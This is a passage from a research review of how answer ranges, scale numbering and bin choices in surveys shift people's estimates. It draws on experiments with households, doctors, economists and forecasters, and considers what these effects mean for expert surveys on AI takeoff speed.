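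These experiments also tested whether people have an accurate estimate but avoid options that would make them look extreme. If so, the range should affect answers most when people describe themselves, and it should have a larger effect on people who worry about their public image. Neither prediction held. The effect was almost the same in students with high and low concern for their image, at 27 and 26 points. This makes it more likely that the options changed what people estimated, at least for harmless topics in anonymous questionnaires. An expert who has to defend an opinion to colleagues may feel more pressure to avoid the ends of a list.

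### Different numbers for the same positions

Changing only the numbers attached to answer options can also influence answers. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) gives further details of the German survey on success in life, in which renumbering the scale cut the share of low ratings from 34% to 13%. Interviewers showed 1,032 adults a picture of a ladder with 11 rungs, numbered either from 0 to 10 or from −5 to 5. With both scales converted to 0 to 10, the average rating was 6.4 for the first version and 7.3 for the version with negative numbers.

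A follow-up with 101 students produced larger differences. Their average rating of their own success rose from 6.0 to 7.4, and of their parents' success from 7.0 to 8.1. The effect was about as strong for parents as for the students themselves, unlike in the television and beer experiments. This fits an explanation based on the meaning of the scale, which should change in the same way whoever the question is about.

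The researchers tested that explanation by asking 22 other students to interpret someone else's rating of his exam success. When he had chosen −3 on the scale from −5 to 5, the students guessed that he had failed about 1.7 exams. When he had chosen the same position on the scale from 0 to 10, which was labelled 2, they guessed 0.9, so the negative number had made the answer sound worse.

The range of frequencies offered as answers can also change how people interpret a question. Schwarz and Hippler describe an experiment in which people reported how often they felt "really annoyed". Those who chose from low frequencies later gave more extreme examples of annoyance, apparently because they had inferred that the question was about rare and serious events. Experts could likewise infer the meaning of an undefined "takeoff" from the answer options.

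### Payment cards

Economists often ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as protecting a coastline from oil spills. Many of these surveys use a payment card, a list of sums from which the respondent chooses. People can't look up a past purchase, so they have to work out an answer on the spot, which makes the task more like estimating takeoff speed than recalling a holiday.

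*Willingness to pay for social health insurance among informal sector workers*, a 2007 study from Wuhan, China, describes two biases that may arise when people choose a sum from a card. Range bias is the influence of the highest sum on the card on people's answers, and mid-point bias is the tendency to choose sums from the middle of the card. According to the study, there was little empirical evidence for either.

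The main evidence against such biases comes from *A Test for Payment Card Biases* (1996), by Rowe and colleagues. Their cards used exponential spacing, so the gaps between the sums grew towards the top. The four versions ended at $200, $1,000, $5,000 and $10,000, and had very different middle values. Only the card ending at $200 produced significantly different answers. Rowe and colleagues concluded that range matters only if the card leaves out high sums that some people would want to choose. The $200 card could then have produced different answers only because people willing to pay more, such as $500, had no way to record it.

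More recent evidence is less reassuring. In *The impact of the design of payment scales*, Soeteman, van Exel and Bobinac (2016) asked 1,015 Dutch adults what they would pay each month for a medicine that removed a risk of spending a year in worse health. People marked on a card the sums they would definitely pay and definitely not pay, then stated an exact amount between the two. One version of the card listed 23 sums up to €500, and the other listed 16 sums up to €2,500. The average stated amount was €53 with the first version and €154 with the second.

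A few very large answers don't seem to explain the whole difference between the two averages, though they could have raised the second. When Soeteman and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the answers, which reduces the influence of extreme values, and adjusted for income and other characteristics, answers were still about 2.4 times as high with the second card. The effect didn't detectably depend on how certain people were that they would really pay the amount they stated.

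It is unclear which feature of the cards caused the effect. The highest sum was five times as large on the second card, but the middle of the list also rose from €18 to about €138, and the sums were further apart. Many people repeated a sum they had seen. With the first card, 78% of the final answers matched a sum on the card, and with the second, 51% did. An open question asked after a list is therefore a poor substitute for one asked without a list.

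Other studies have found effects of varying size. Soeteman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dubourg and colleagues, with only 94 participants, in which a card ending at £1,500 produced answers 2.65 times as high as one ending at £500. In *How Sensitive are Environmental Values to Payment Card Design in Contingent Valuation?*, Skeie, Lindhjem and colleagues (2025) compared several card designs in a national survey about preventing oil spill damage. They report that the design changed the average answer by at most 43%, and they describe the differences between the cards as subtle.

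The order of the sums can matter too. Soeteman and colleagues cite a study by Smith in which people gave higher answers when a card listed sums from high to low than when the sums were in ascending or random order. This suggests that respondents anchored on the first numbers they saw. Order effects are rare on verbal scales, but Smith's result is more relevant to takeoff estimates.

*A Stated Preference Study to Explore Market-Based Instruments to Reduce Car Usage* (2025) uses the spacing that Rowe and colleagues tested. It bases its sums on the formula (1 + *k*)^(*n* − 1), where *n* is the position on the list. With *k* = 0.6, each value is 1.6 times the one before. A list of takeoff durations that started at one day would reach 110 days at the 11th value and 33 years at the 21st. It could cover nearly every serious opinion, including the short durations, but the 1996 results don't rule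 out that the middle of the list would influence experts.

### From viewing habits to takeoff forecasts

The results for mundane habits and for other people's behaviour suggest that answers about AI takeoff should be very sensitive to the range of options, because nobody can recall a takeoff. The answer lists in takeoff surveys could also differ far more than those in the experiments. In the 1985 study, the highest boundary in one list was less than twice that in the other, whereas one takeoff survey might stop at two years and another at fifty.

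However, some experts already have a settled view of takeoff. By contrast, the participants in the television experiments had probably never thought about how much television they watched in a week, and people rarely consider what they would pay to avoid a small health risk.

Most of the experiments also used questions about people's own habits or preferences, and none used a forecast. The question about a typical undergraduate comes closest, but students meet other undergraduates every day. People filling in a payment card state a preference, which they may form while they answer. Later events could prove a takeoff forecast wrong, but not a stated preference. It is hard to say whether the prospect of being proved wrong makes forecasters more careful, particularly if they expect to wait decades for the result.

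These effect sizes therefore can't be used to correct takeoff surveys. If a list with longer durations shifted experts as much as it shifted the television viewers of 1985, the share expecting takeoff to last more than, say, five years could rise from 16% to 37%, but the real shift could be larger or close to zero. The direction is easier to predict, since longer options should lead to longer estimates.

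Even that prediction applies mainly to surveys in which experts choose one duration from a list. A question about the chance of vastly superhuman AI within 2 years and within 30 years offers no such list. Experts might still infer from the two time frames what range the researchers consider plausible, but the television and payment-card experiments didn't test this format.

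## Experiments that changed how outcomes were divided into bins

Partition dependence is the tendency of people's probability estimates to change when a survey divides the same outcomes into different bins. Researchers have run experiments to test for it in judgements about weather, job applications, sports results and inflation, but not AI takeoff. The effect appeared in most of these experiments, and its size ranged from negligible to very large.

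### Two wordings of one question

A question's wording can suggest a set of bins even if it lists none. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two outcomes, yes or no, and an ignorance prior of 1/2, while the second suggests seven outcomes and a prior of 1/7.

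Ding and Feldman have collected the original results. In an experiment with 94 people and three questions of this kind, 49% of those who read the many-outcomes wording answered with the equal share, compared with 19% of those who read the yes-or-no wording. To check whether "the hottest day will be Sunday" simply sounds less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich also asked whether the hottest day would be a weekday. Equal shares give 5/7, or 71%, for a weekday, so the many-outcomes wording should raise the answer. The average rose from 61% to 72%, though with only 42 people.

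Ding and Feldman repeated these experiments online with 603 American adults. Each person answered every question in one of the two styles. The table shows the average probabilities and the effect size (Cohen's *d*), which is positive where the difference was in the predicted direction.

| Event | Yes-or-no wording | Many-outcomes wording | Equal share | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
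| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 31.9% | 26.7% | 14% | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 27.7% | 25.1% | 14% | 0.15 |
| IBM's share price rises most of 30 companies | 19.8% | 18.0% | 3% | 0.08 |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% | 71% | 0.48 |
| A job applicant gets an offer | 59.9% | 47.5% | 10% | 0.40 |

All the differences are in the predicted direction, but most are smaller than in 2003, and the one for IBM could easily be chance. The lacrosse result was significant on a test that compares ranks but not on one that compares averages. Ding and Feldman had decided beforehand to call the replication successful if at least three of the four original experiments held up. Three did, but they counted the experiment with the first three questions because two of the three held up, a rule they added after seeing the data. They describe partition dependence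 as more nuanced and context-dependent than expected, which seems fair because the effect ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points across five simple questions.

The IBM question may have failed because the number of alternatives was too obvious. About 41% of people gave an answer close to 1/30 under either wording, so many probably divided by 30 without prompting. People who answered this question first did show a difference between the wordings (21.9% against 13.9%), but those who answered it later showed none. The later group may have learned from the other questions to count alternatives, though Ding and Feldman think the order probably mattered very little. Takeoff has no obvious number of alternatives, because people can divide the time after HLMI into days, years or decades.

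In the experiment that failed outright, people chose between $10 for sure and a bet that paid $50 if IBM's shares rose more than those of any other company in the index. The original 2003 version used General Motors instead of IBM, and 23% took the bet under the yes-or-no wording, compared with 11% under the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. The two versions aren't quite comparable, because the original participants had a chance of receiving what they chose, while those in the replication only imagined it. A peer review included in Espinosa (2025), *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, offers another possible explanation, that choices and stated probabilities behave differently.

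Other experiments on choices have also produced mixed results. In three experiments with 300 participants, Zax, Bass and colleagues found that dividing sweets among bowls had no clear effect on which ones people took. Ding and Feldman cite a successful replication of related work by Li and Feldman. These results matter less here than the ones in the table because takeoff surveys ask for probabilities rather than choices.

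Letting people give a range of probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people stated a lower and an upper probability, and both depended on the partition. Some people widened their range when the wording suggested one partition and the correct answer required another. An expert torn between two ways of dividing up takeoff could show this with a wider range, but not with a single number.

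### Knowledge of the subject

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, by Fox and Clemen, tested explicit lists of events rather than wordings. Two of its five studies found partition dependence both for separate events and for continuous quantities, which is relevant because the duration of takeoff is continuous. Two more found that knowledge of the subject reduces the bias. The last found the bias among top experts in decision analysis, who study how to obtain probabilities from people. Skill with probabilities evidently doesn't remove the bias, at least when experts know less about the subject than about the method.

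Learning experiments by See and colleagues (2006) support the same conclusion. People saw how often different events occurred before judging how likely each was, and those who were more confident in what they had learned showed less bias. Nobody can watch a series of takeoffs, so an expert's confidence about takeoff has to come from arguments and models. It is unclear whether that confidence reduces bias as much as confidence based on observed frequencies.

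People can have relevant information and still be influenced by how a question is worded. In the job question, Ding and Feldman's participants learned that the company would make offers to 10 of 100 applicants. They also read part of a letter that described the applicant as cheerful, bright and hardworking, but somewhat set in her ways. The wording still moved the average by 12 points, more than twice as much as in the question about the hottest day, for which participants were given no information. A letter like this makes an offer more likely but doesn't suggest a particular probability. Much of what AI researchers know may likewise be relevant to takeoff without suggesting particular probabilities.

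### Prediction markets

Survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, so the effect might disappear when people can profit from being right. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) tested this with prediction markets in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*. Traders in these markets buy and sell claims that pay out if a particular event happens. If a claim that pays $10 trades at $6.50, the price implies a 65% probability that the event will happen.

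A summary under the same title by The Journalist's Resource describes the first experiment, in which 192 people traded claims on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each quantity into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for another. For the temperature in Münster, traders with separate intervals priced 20–23.9°C at 0.354 and 24°C or more at 0.496, a total of 0.85. Traders with a single interval for 20°C or more priced it at 0.707.

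The average gap between the prices of the separate and the merged intervals was 0.149 for weather, 0.229 for sports and 0.267 for finance. These gaps are very large for this design, since traders who knew nothing and priced all intervals equally would have produced a gap of 0.333. Every trader saw three intervals, and the same outcomes made up two thirds of one group's list and one third of the other's. If the prices in each group added up to about 1, the linear model from the discussion of the ignorance prior gives *w*, the weight on people's own beliefs, as 0.55 for weather, 0.31 for sports and 0.20 for finance. Prices that added up to more than 1 could explain part of the gap, and the true weights would then be higher.

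Trading corrected the prices less than it might have because the two groups couldn't trade with each other. Anyone with access to both markets could have profited by buying the merged interval at 0.707 and selling its two parts for a total of 0.85. A takeoff survey doesn't allow this kind of correction either, since each expert sees only one list of answer options.

In a second experiment, 456 players traded over several weeks on the basketball playoffs and the football World Cup of 2006. In an example from Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, one group could bet on the Miami Heat getting 4–7 wins or 8–11 wins, while the other could bet only on 4–11. The researchers also recorded the players' own probability estimates, so the result doesn't depend on market prices alone. According to The Journalist's Resource, the estimates for separate intervals added up to more than the estimate for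 the merged interval, by a median of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for football.

The evidence from real markets comes from more experienced people but is harder to interpret, because nobody assigned the intervals at random. In 153 markets on economic indicators, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, prices predicted the indicators adequately but were biased towards equal probabilities for all the intervals. Across 6.3 million horse-race starts, bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running. A weak horse presumably has a better chance against four rivals than against ten, so that result depends on how well the researchers measured the horses' true chances. Sonnemann and colleagues argue that each of the four results might have its own explanation, but only partition dependence explains all of them.

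### Inflation forecasts on thirteen lists

Central banks ask households to spread probabilities over bins for future inflation. This is the closest parallel to a takeoff question with bins, because both ask for a forecast of a continuous quantity and the designer has to choose a range. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, varied the list used by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It has ten bins, with boundaries at 0, ±2, ±4, ±8 and ±12%, where negative values mean deflation. In December 2021, when American inflation was about 7%, the researchers randomly assigned 1,301 adults to this list or one of 12 others.

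In four of the lists, all the boundaries were moved up or down, and in four others they were multiplied by a constant. The spread in the table is the average standard deviation of individual forecasts, which measures how uncertain people appear to be.

| List | Lowest and highest boundary | Mean forecast | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | −12% and 12% | 5.56% | 3.08 |
| 12 points lower | −24% and 0% | −0.32% | 3.78 |
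| 4 points lower | −16% and 8% | 4.31% | 3.30 |
| 4 points higher | −8% and 16% | 6.59% | 3.38 |
| 12 points higher | 0% and 24% | 8.15% | 3.54 |
| A quarter as wide | −3% and 3% | 2.61% | 1.07 |
| Half as wide | −6% and 6% | 4.55% | 1.84 |
| Twice as wide | −24% and 24% | 6.23% | 6.08 |
| Four times as wide | −48% and 48% | 10.98% | 8.85 |

Some of these differences arise only because the bins limit what people can report. The lowest list puts every inflation rate above zero in a single open-ended bin, so someone certain of 7% inflation could not report that figure. Analysts then have to assume how far the bin extends. The mean of −0.32% therefore doesn't show that people expected prices to fall.

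The probability of deflation is a better measure because all five lists that differ only in position have a boundary at zero. The next table shows how many of the ten bins were for deflation. The last column shows the results of the linear model with *w* = 0.83 and a true belief in deflation of just under 1%. These values reproduce the answers on the standard list and on the list 4 points higher.

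| List | Bins for deflation | Reported probability | Linear model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 points lower | 9 | 35.7% | 16.2% |
| 4 points lower | 7 | 18.4% | 12.8% |
| Standard | 5 | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 4 points higher | 3 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 12 points higher | 1 | 3.0% | 2.4% |

If the model is right about the standard list, nearly all the deflation people reported there came from the bins rather than their beliefs. That is plausible, because only one of the 101 people with this list said they expected deflation when asked directly. The model also does well for the highest list, but it predicts less than half the deflation people reported on the lowest one, so something else must have added to the effect there. People may have taken the middle of the list as a hint about what the researchers expected, or misread a page on which nine out of ten lines mentioned deflation.

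Changing the width of the list mostly changed how uncertain people seemed. They used about six bins on average, however wide the bins were. On the narrowest list, anyone who expected inflation to stay near 7% should have put almost all their probability in the top bin. But people gave a 26% chance to inflation between −2% and 2%, compared with 13% on the standard list. That range covered six in ten bins on the narrowest list and two in ten on the standard one, so the change in probability implies a *w* of about 0.67. A similar comparison for the widest list gives 0.61.

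The same habit could produce misleading results about takeoff. Suppose one survey offers ten one-month bins and another offers ten three-year bins. If experts spread their probabilities over six bins in both, their estimates will span six months in the first survey and 18 years in the second. A reader who saw only the published ranges would think the two groups disagreed about how predictable takeoff is.

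The remaining four lists kept the outer boundaries and only split or merged bins near the centre. They test partition dependence most cleanly, because the range and midpoint stay the same. When Becker and colleagues split the central bins to make 14 bins in total, the probability of inflation between −2% and 2% rose from 13.0% to 20.5%. When they merged the six bins between −8% and 8% into two, the probability of that range fell from 68.5% to 58.9%. The mean forecast hardly changed in either case, so readers of a survey that published only the mean would have missed the effect.

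Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, included two of the altered lists in its household survey in June 2022, with 4,094 usable responses. Moving the list up by 4 points cut the reported probability of deflation from 7.1% to 3.7%, which again implies a *w* of about 0.83. The split bins raised the reported probability of inflation between −2% and 2% from 5.7% to 8.8%, a factor of 1.54, compared with 1.57 in the American survey. The American results are unlikely to be due to chance, since a much larger sample in another country closely matched them.

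It is less clear whether the lists changed what people believed. In the American survey, people gave a single best estimate of inflation after filling in the bins, and the position of the list had no significant effect on that estimate. Of the 99 people given the lowest list, 95 said they expected inflation, just after giving deflation an average probability of 36%. This suggests that the bins distorted how people expressed their beliefs more than the beliefs themselves. Becker and colleagues also consider the opposite view, that people sensibly treated the list as information. In support, they note that the lowest list moved the mean further than the highest one did. This would be expected if people started from a belief of around 6%, because the middle of the lowest list is further from that figure. But the lowest list also had only one bin for positive inflation, which could produce the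 same asymmetry.

Becker and colleagues compared respondents by education, financial literacy and knowledge of the central bank's inflation target, and found only scattered signs that better-informed people were less affected. This doesn't fit well with Fox and Clemen's finding that the bias shrinks with knowledge. But with about a hundred people per list, the survey could have missed a moderate difference, and someone can know the official target without having a firm view of next year's inflation.

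Using the same bins every year wouldn't remove the distortion from trends. In the linear model, the bins add a fixed amount to the reported probability, but they also shrink any change in belief to *w* times its size. Suppose experts raise their probability of a takeoff within a year from 20% to 60% between two rounds of a survey, and three of the survey's five bins lie below one year. With *w* = 0.7, they would report 32% and then 60%, a rise of 28 points instead of 40. If a survey adjusts its bins to keep up with events, the distortion can also change when beliefs don't. *Measuring inflation expectations* (Becker, Dürsch and Eife, 2026), the journal version of the study, warns that density forecasts may create spurious changes in reported uncertainty.

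### The same forecast without bins

Another experiment in the Bundesbank survey, reported in Pavlova's *Framing Effects in Consumer Expectations Surveys* (2024), removed the bins for some households. In September 2020, one group filled in the usual bins, while another gave the lowest, highest and most likely rate of inflation. Pavlova fitted a triangular distribution to those three numbers to get a mean and standard deviation that could be compared with the first group's. Without bins, the mean forecast was higher (4.3% rather than 2.1%) and the average standard deviation was lower (0.87 rather than 1.84).

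The higher mean fits the idea that a list centred on zero had been pulling forecasts down. The smaller spread has at least two explanations. Bins may lead people to put some probability on outcomes they consider impossible, and people who have to name a minimum and a maximum may forget about unlikely outcomes. The experiment can't show which format came closer to what the households believed. More people also skipped the question when it had no bins (13.4% against 6.7%), so the two groups who answered may have differed slightly.

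The gap between the two formats was about 2.1 percentage points smaller among people with a college education. They may have had clearer expectations or been better at expressing them in both formats.

### How strongly bins might affect takeoff estimates

Takeoff has most of the features that seem to strengthen partition dependence, since it is unfamiliar and has no natural set of alternatives. Households had lived with inflation for years, yet changing the bins still changed their answers substantially. But AI researchers are probably more comfortable with probabilities than the average household, and some have already made their own takeoff forecasts.

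The experiments allow a rough estimate of how much the bins would affect experts' answers if experts behaved like one of the groups studied. Suppose one survey gives a takeoff within a year one bin out of four, and another gives it three out of five. With the *w* of 0.83 from the deflation answers, the second survey would report a probability about 6 percentage points higher. The difference would be 14 points with the 0.61 from the widest inflation list, and 28 points with the 0.20 from the financial markets in the laboratory. The lower end seems more likely for experts who have thought about takeoff before, but no experiment has tested this. The estimates also rely on the linear model, which failed badly for the most extreme inflation list.

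Fixed-years questions have no printed bins, but they may still pull answers towards 50%. If *w* = 0.83, an expert who believes that vastly superhuman AI has a 5% chance of arriving within two years of HLMI and a 90% chance of arriving within 30 would report about 13% and 83%. Her answers would overstate the probability she gives to both a very fast and a very slow takeoff.

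## Whether experts and trained forecasters are affected

Most of the people in the experiments described so far were students, members of household panels or online volunteers. AI researchers' answers could be more robust, because some already have an opinion about takeoff and nearly all of them work with numbers every day. Few researchers have tested whether experts resist the influence of answer options, but there is evidence on doctors, development researchers and economic forecasters, and none of these groups was immune.

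### Doctors reading a patient's answer

In the medical experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, 67 doctors at Swedish hospitals and 80 first-year medical students judged symptoms that patients had supposedly reported on a checklist. The doctors had worked for 8.5 years on average. One patient, for example, had ticked that she lacked energy "about twice a week". For half the participants, this was the fifth of six options on a list of low frequencies. For the others, it was the second of six on a list that went up to more than once a day. Doctors who saw the low list rated the symptom's severity at 4.1 out of 10, compared with 2.3 for those who saw the high list.

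The table gives average ratings for all six symptoms in the experiment, on scales from 0 to 10.

| Rating | Low list | High list | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity, according to doctors | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Severity, according to students | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Need to see a doctor, according to doctors | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Need to see a doctor, according to students | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 |

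Years of practice made no detectable difference to the size of the effect. The researchers had expected doctors to be less affected, and they suggest that knowledge helps only if it readily comes to mind during the judgement.

Experience did seem to help when participants were asked a different question, what might be causing each symptom. For three of the six symptoms, students were more likely to suggest a psychological cause when they had seen the high list, whereas the doctors' first suggestions didn't detectably depend on the list. The doctors' knowledge may have protected them only on this question because they learn what causes chest pain or vomiting, but not which symptoms count as a 4 out of 10.

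The doctors were interpreting someone else's answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the options would have changed a report of their own. They also had very little information, since each patient had reported only one symptom. With a full medical history, or a checklist they used every week, they might have relied less on the answer options. The closest parallel in AI is an expert who reads that a colleague expects takeoff to last three years and must judge whether that is fast, which is a different task from estimating the duration themselves.

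### Researchers forecasting field experiments

The closest published design to a takeoff survey is the pre-registered experiment in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020). It asked 106 people to predict the results of three large field experiments in development economics that were still under way. The forecasters were 33 faculty members, 40 PhD students, 27 other researchers and 6 practitioners. Some worked at organisations such as the World Bank and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and others answered through a Berkeley mailing list or Twitter.

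One of the field experiments tested whether home visits in Mozambique led more households to get tested for HIV. Another tested a training programme for teachers of entrepreneurship in Rwanda, and the third gave poor households cash, sometimes with other assets and help with nutrition. The forecasters made 772 predictions about ten outcomes across the three experiments. They gave their answers as effect sizes in standard deviations (SD), or in ordinary units that the researchers later converted. An effect of 0.2 SD means the programme shifts the average by a fifth of the usual spread between people or households.

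DellaVigna and colleagues randomly varied four features of the survey:

| Feature | One version | Average forecast | Other version | Average forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect size in an example shown beforehand | 0.1 SD | 0.16 | 0.3 SD | 0.17 |
| Units | Ordinary units | 0.16 | SD | 0.17 |
| Way of answering | Typed number | 0.16 | Slider | 0.17 |
| Ends of the slider | ±0.5 SD | 0.12 | ±1.0 SD | 0.21 |

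Only the endpoints of the slider affected the forecasts. The 37 people given the wide slider made forecasts about 75% higher on average than the 33 given the narrow one. Based on the published standard errors, the true difference is probably between 0.05 and 0.13 standard deviations. The average was higher with the wide slider for all ten outcomes, but the gap varied a lot. For HIV testing, the average was 0.20 with the narrow slider and 0.23 with the wide one, while for test scores in Rwanda the averages were 0.18 and 0.32.

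A recording limit can't explain this result. If the narrow slider had cut off high forecasts, many answers would have piled up at its upper end of 0.5 SD, but only one person using it gave that forecast, and the whole distribution moved. Clarification also seems an unlikely explanation, because the forecasters had read a description of each study and knew which outcome they were predicting.

A pull towards the middle also doesn't easily explain the shift, because both sliders had zero at the centre. The average forecast was 24% of the way from zero to the upper end on the narrow slider and 21% of the way on the wide one. A simpler explanation may be that people started with the impression that the effect would be positive but fairly small, then picked a position that looked fairly small on the slider in front of them. This fits range-frequency theory, in which judgements depend partly on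 how far up the range a value lies. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that forecasters either inferred something from the ends of the slider or anchored on them. The example shown beforehand had no detectable effect, which is some evidence against anchoring, though an effect of a few hundredths of an SD could have gone undetected.

A computer had assigned the slider at random, but if the forecasters did treat its ends as information, that was reasonable. The people running the survey had worked with the teams behind the field experiments, so they could easily have known what results were plausible.

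The experiment can't show which slider produced better forecasts because the results weren't known at the time. An average of 0.12 SD matches the average effect in 635 earlier results from development programmes, which DellaVigna and colleagues cite for comparison. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), a later study of 100 projects, found that forecasters overestimate effects on average. Both findings make the lower forecasts look more plausible in general, but these three programmes could still be unusually effective.

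The narrow and wide sliders shifted the average in opposite directions and their effects nearly cancelled out, so a survey that compared only typed answers with sliders would have found no difference. Finding that one change of format makes no difference is therefore weak evidence that format doesn't matter in general.

Suppose a takeoff survey gave half its experts a slider from 0 to 10 years and the rest a slider from 0 to 20 years. If the experts behaved like these forecasters, an average of 3 years on the short slider would become just over 5 years on the long one. The effect could be larger, because the middle of the slider would also move and because there are no earlier takeoffs to consult. It could also be smaller, because the forecasters were reading about unfamiliar studies, while some AI experts have spent years thinking about takeoff, and because the forecasters were paid, if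 at all, for finishing the survey rather than for being accurate.

The comparison of averages also doesn't show whether seniority reduces the slider's effect. Faculty members gave about the same forecasts as PhD students, but the paper doesn't compare how much the choice of slider changed each group's forecasts. Only about 11 faculty members would have used each slider, too few for a useful comparison.

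### Economic forecasters whose bins changed

In the U.S. Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists at banks, forecasting firms and universities assign probabilities to bins for inflation and economic growth. An average of about 32 people take part each quarter, and they find out within two years how accurate they were. Their forecasts are therefore a good test of whether practice and feedback make people immune to the choice of bins.

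In early 2014, the survey narrowed its ten bins for one measure of inflation from one percentage point to half a point. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, estimate that this reduced the recorded standard deviation of the average forecaster's distribution by about a third. The change wasn't randomized, so a calmer economy could also explain the drop. But the survey kept the same bins for two measures of core inflation, which leave out food and energy, and recorded uncertainty about those stayed roughly stable in 2014. Actual inflation didn't become noticeably less volatile either. It is hard to think of an event that would have made forecasters more certain about one measure of inflation but not the other two.

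Wide bins also record a distribution less precisely, which can make it look broader, but this doesn't seem to explain much of the change. Knüppel and Pavlova cite a study by Lahiri and Wang in which merging narrow bins into wide ones had only minor effects on measured uncertainty. Knüppel and Pavlova also report Glas and Hartmann's (2022) count of the bins forecasters used before and after the bins narrowed from one percentage point to half a point. Forecasters had used four bins on average, so they would have needed about eight of the narrower ones to express the same beliefs. They used only five, which means their distributions shrank from spanning about four percentage points to two and a half.

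Knüppel and Pavlova summarise the relationship with a formula:

recorded standard deviation = *c* × (bin width)^γ

Here *c* is a constant that depends on how far ahead people are forecasting. If γ is 0, forecasters report the same uncertainty whatever the width of the bins. If γ is 1, they fill the same number of bins regardless of the values printed beside them. The estimate of γ for 2014 is 0.56, so halving the bin width multiplies the standard deviation by 0.5^0.56, or 0.68. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues on American households, halving the bin width implies a γ of 0.74, and the other changes of width imply values from 0.76 to 0.98. The economists were thus less affected by bin width than the households, though the two surveys differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

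An average of 0.56 could come from a mix of experts unaffected by the answer options and experts who ignored the options' widths altogether. To check this, Knüppel and Pavlova estimated γ separately for each of 46 people who had made forecasts both before and after the change. The estimates had a single peak around an average of 0.64, with no sign of two groups. Individual estimates are noisy, so a few of the 46 may have been unaffected, but most probably weren't.

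The same experts can look well calibrated or far too confident depending on the width of the bins. In their first-quarter forecasts of the following year's inflation, these economists had a typical error of about 1.2 percentage points, excluding the exceptional year 2022. According to the formula, they would report an average standard deviation of about 1.2 points with two-point bins, 0.8 with one-point bins and under 0.6 with half-point bins.

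In the earlier example of two takeoff surveys, a γ of 0.56 would make the spread recorded with three-year bins about seven times as large as the spread recorded with one-month bins, instead of 36 times. Extending the formula from a single halving to a factor of 36 is speculative, but even half that effect would make the two surveys seem to come from different fields.

#### Changes that coincided with other events

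A change in a survey's bins can easily be mistaken for a change in forecasters' opinions. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, announced a 2% inflation target in January 2012, two years before the survey's bins changed. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2024) shows that comparing forecasts from before and after the announcement can mix up the effects of the target and the new bins. Forecasters usually report more uncertainty when they expect inflation to be further from the target. The variance of their distributions grew by 0.291 for each point of distance before the announcement and by only 0.072 afterwards. That drop would suggest the target was very successful, but 1,446 of the 1,744 later observations came from the new bins. Among forecasts that used the old bins, the figure rose from 0.291 to 0.474 after the announcement.

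A takeoff survey could mislead its readers in the same way if it added shorter durations to its answer options soon after the release of a powerful new model. Experts might then report a faster takeoff because of the model, the new options or both.

Most other changes to the bins are harder to interpret because the economy was changing too:

| Survey question | Change to the bins | Recorded uncertainty | Other events |
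| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US inflation and growth, 1992 | Width halved to 1 point | Fell markedly | Both had been less volatile since the 1980s, and the survey had a new organiser |
| US growth, 2020 | Most bins widened, some to 6 points | Rose strongly | Start of the COVID-19 pandemic |
| US growth, 2024 | Most bins halved, but not the central three | No large change | Growth had become steadier again |
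| Euro area inflation, 2024 | Moved to centre on 2%, same width | Fell noticeably | Inflation was returning to 2% |

When Knüppel and Pavlova used their estimate from 2014 to adjust the other American figures, the apparent break in 1992 almost disappeared. Uncertainty about growth still rose in 2020, but considerably less than in the raw figures. Redesigning bins makes little difference when experts hardly use them. In 2024, for example, about 90% of the probability lay in the three central bins, which hadn't changed.

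The organisers of the European survey have often changed its bins when opinions were also likely to change. According to *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023), the European Central Bank (ECB) shifted the bins after the financial crisis and COVID-19 so that forecasters could give more detail about outcomes previously considered extreme. Because the old bins had limited what forecasters could record, it is difficult to separate the effect of the new bins from that of the crises.

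The October 2024 change was smaller. The 2.0–2.4% inflation bin became 1.8–2.2%, and the other bins shifted to match. A forecaster who expected exactly 2% could now put most of her probability in one bin instead of splitting it between two. The ECB (2024) acknowledged that the new bins might explain part of the fall in individual uncertainty. It also noted that forecasters' single best estimates had moved closer together. Since those estimates didn't involve bins, some of the fall in uncertainty was probably real.

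### Prior opinions

The economic forecasters produce inflation forecasts for a living, so they should have little need for hints from the questionnaire. When the European bins moved in 2024, the average best estimates for the next two years changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. Of 38 people who had also given a long-term forecast in the previous round, 26 left it unchanged. This was a fairly easy test, because the bins moved by only about a quarter of a percentage point and the forecasters didn't need them to give a best estimate. Still, it suggests that answer options have less effect on the best estimates of people who already have a settled opinion.

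The American results suggest that expertise protects the median from the influence of answer options better than it protects the rest of the distribution. An expert may have believed for years that takeoff will last about four years without ever deciding whether the chance of more than ten years is 10% or 25%. She could then give the same median on every list of answer options but very different probabilities for the extremes. Governments often most want to know these probabilities, because a small chance of a takeoff lasting only weeks might justify expensive preparations.

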